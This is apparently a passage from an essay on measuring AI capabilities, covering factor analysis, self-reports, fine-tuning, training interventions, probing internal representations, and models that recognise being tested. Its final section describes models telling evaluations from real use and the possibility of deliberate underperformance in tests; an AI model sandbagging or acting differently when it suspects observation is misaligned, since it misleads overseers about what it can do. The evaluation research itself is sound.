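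Across the first three models, coding and mathematics scores rise together perfectly, so one factor accounts for every difference. But extra training on code raises the medium model's coding score by 15 points and leaves its mathematics score almost unchanged. The single factor correctly describes how the three models differ, probably because size improves everything, but it doesn't describe a common mechanism that a developer could strengthen to improve both scores.

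A factor analysis can also miss a capability that every agent has. If 50 models all read English equally well, reading contributes nothing to the differences in their scores, so no reading factor appears, even though none of them could pass any task without it. Two agents with the same θ may also work in different ways. One might find faults by tracing the program's variables and another by recognising common mistakes.

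To learn about one agent, the evaluator has to study variation within that agent. The evaluator could run it with different amounts of reasoning, or test copies saved at successive stages of training, to see which scores rise and fall together. The resulting factors could differ from those found by comparing different models.

### Evidence from outside the battery

Asking the model is the easiest way to get further evidence, but its answers may be weak evidence. Contreras compared 25 models' descriptions of their own habits, such as caution and verbosity, with ratings of how they behaved in 2,500 responses. The models' descriptions were highly consistent, but across five traits they correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. People's ratings correlated much better with those of language-model judges, at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. The study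 concerns habits, and models may describe their skills more accurately.

Briefly fine-tuning a model on a task can show whether it failed because the task was unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared models released before and after late 2023. At equal training compute, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned every model on the same data for each task, the advantage disappeared. The newer models had apparently had more practice with such questions, which raised their original scores and made them look generally more capable.

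Fine-tuning can also teach a capability, and here the training sets were large, so the result is better evidence of what the older models could readily learn than of what they could already do. An evaluator who wants to reveal an existing capability should use few examples, none of which demonstrate it. If 20 examples that only show the answer format raise an agent's accuracy from 30% to 85% on kinds of fault that the examples never contain, the examples are very unlikely to have taught it to find those faults. If the examples don't help, the capability may be absent, or 20 examples may be too few.

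**Changing the original training.** On the causal account, increasing a capability without changing anything else should raise scores on a valid test. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that AI researchers can attempt this by changing a model's training data or objective, which psychologists can't do with people, though clean interventions are rare. Firestone describes an example from computer vision. Standard networks usually classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on pictures whose textures were useless for classification, which left only shape to learn from. In one widely used network, the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that were classified by shape rose from 22% to 81%.

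The experiment shows that networks of this design can classify by shape and that their usual training does little to favour this. It doesn't show that the original network could already do so, because retraining produced a different network. It does confirm that the test with conflicting pictures responds to a change in what the network relies on, which ordinary test scores could not have established.

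**Examining internal representations.** Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe's error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a probe applied to an untrained model. The information was therefore present, but the model might not have used it. To test this, they altered the internal activity so that the probe read a different board, and checked whether the model now predicted the moves that were legal on that board. Its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

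Changing the model's representation of the board changed its moves in the expected way, which is strong evidence that the model used that representation to choose them. A battery of Othello games could not have distinguished this model from one that chose the same moves using a large collection of memorised patterns. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, so the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable specification of "debugging" or "reasoning", so it is hard to say which internal pattern would count as the capability.

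### Models that recognise a test

All of these inferences assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to estimate the probability that each was an evaluation. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the evaluation the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance. More capable models have appeared since, and they may well score higher.

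A model that recognises a test when asked about it may not do so unprompted, and may not act differently when it does. Changes in behaviour also matter more for some claims than for others. An agent that is more polite when it suspects a test may still find the same faults. But if a model deliberately underperforms in a test, its scores will understate its capability.

To test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without features that suggest a test, such as invented company names or an unusually neat and complete request. Removing these features must not make the tasks harder, or a drop in the score could come from the added difficulty. If the results are the same, recognition may make no difference, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. In the second case, the comparison does not show how the model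 behaves when it believes the task is real.
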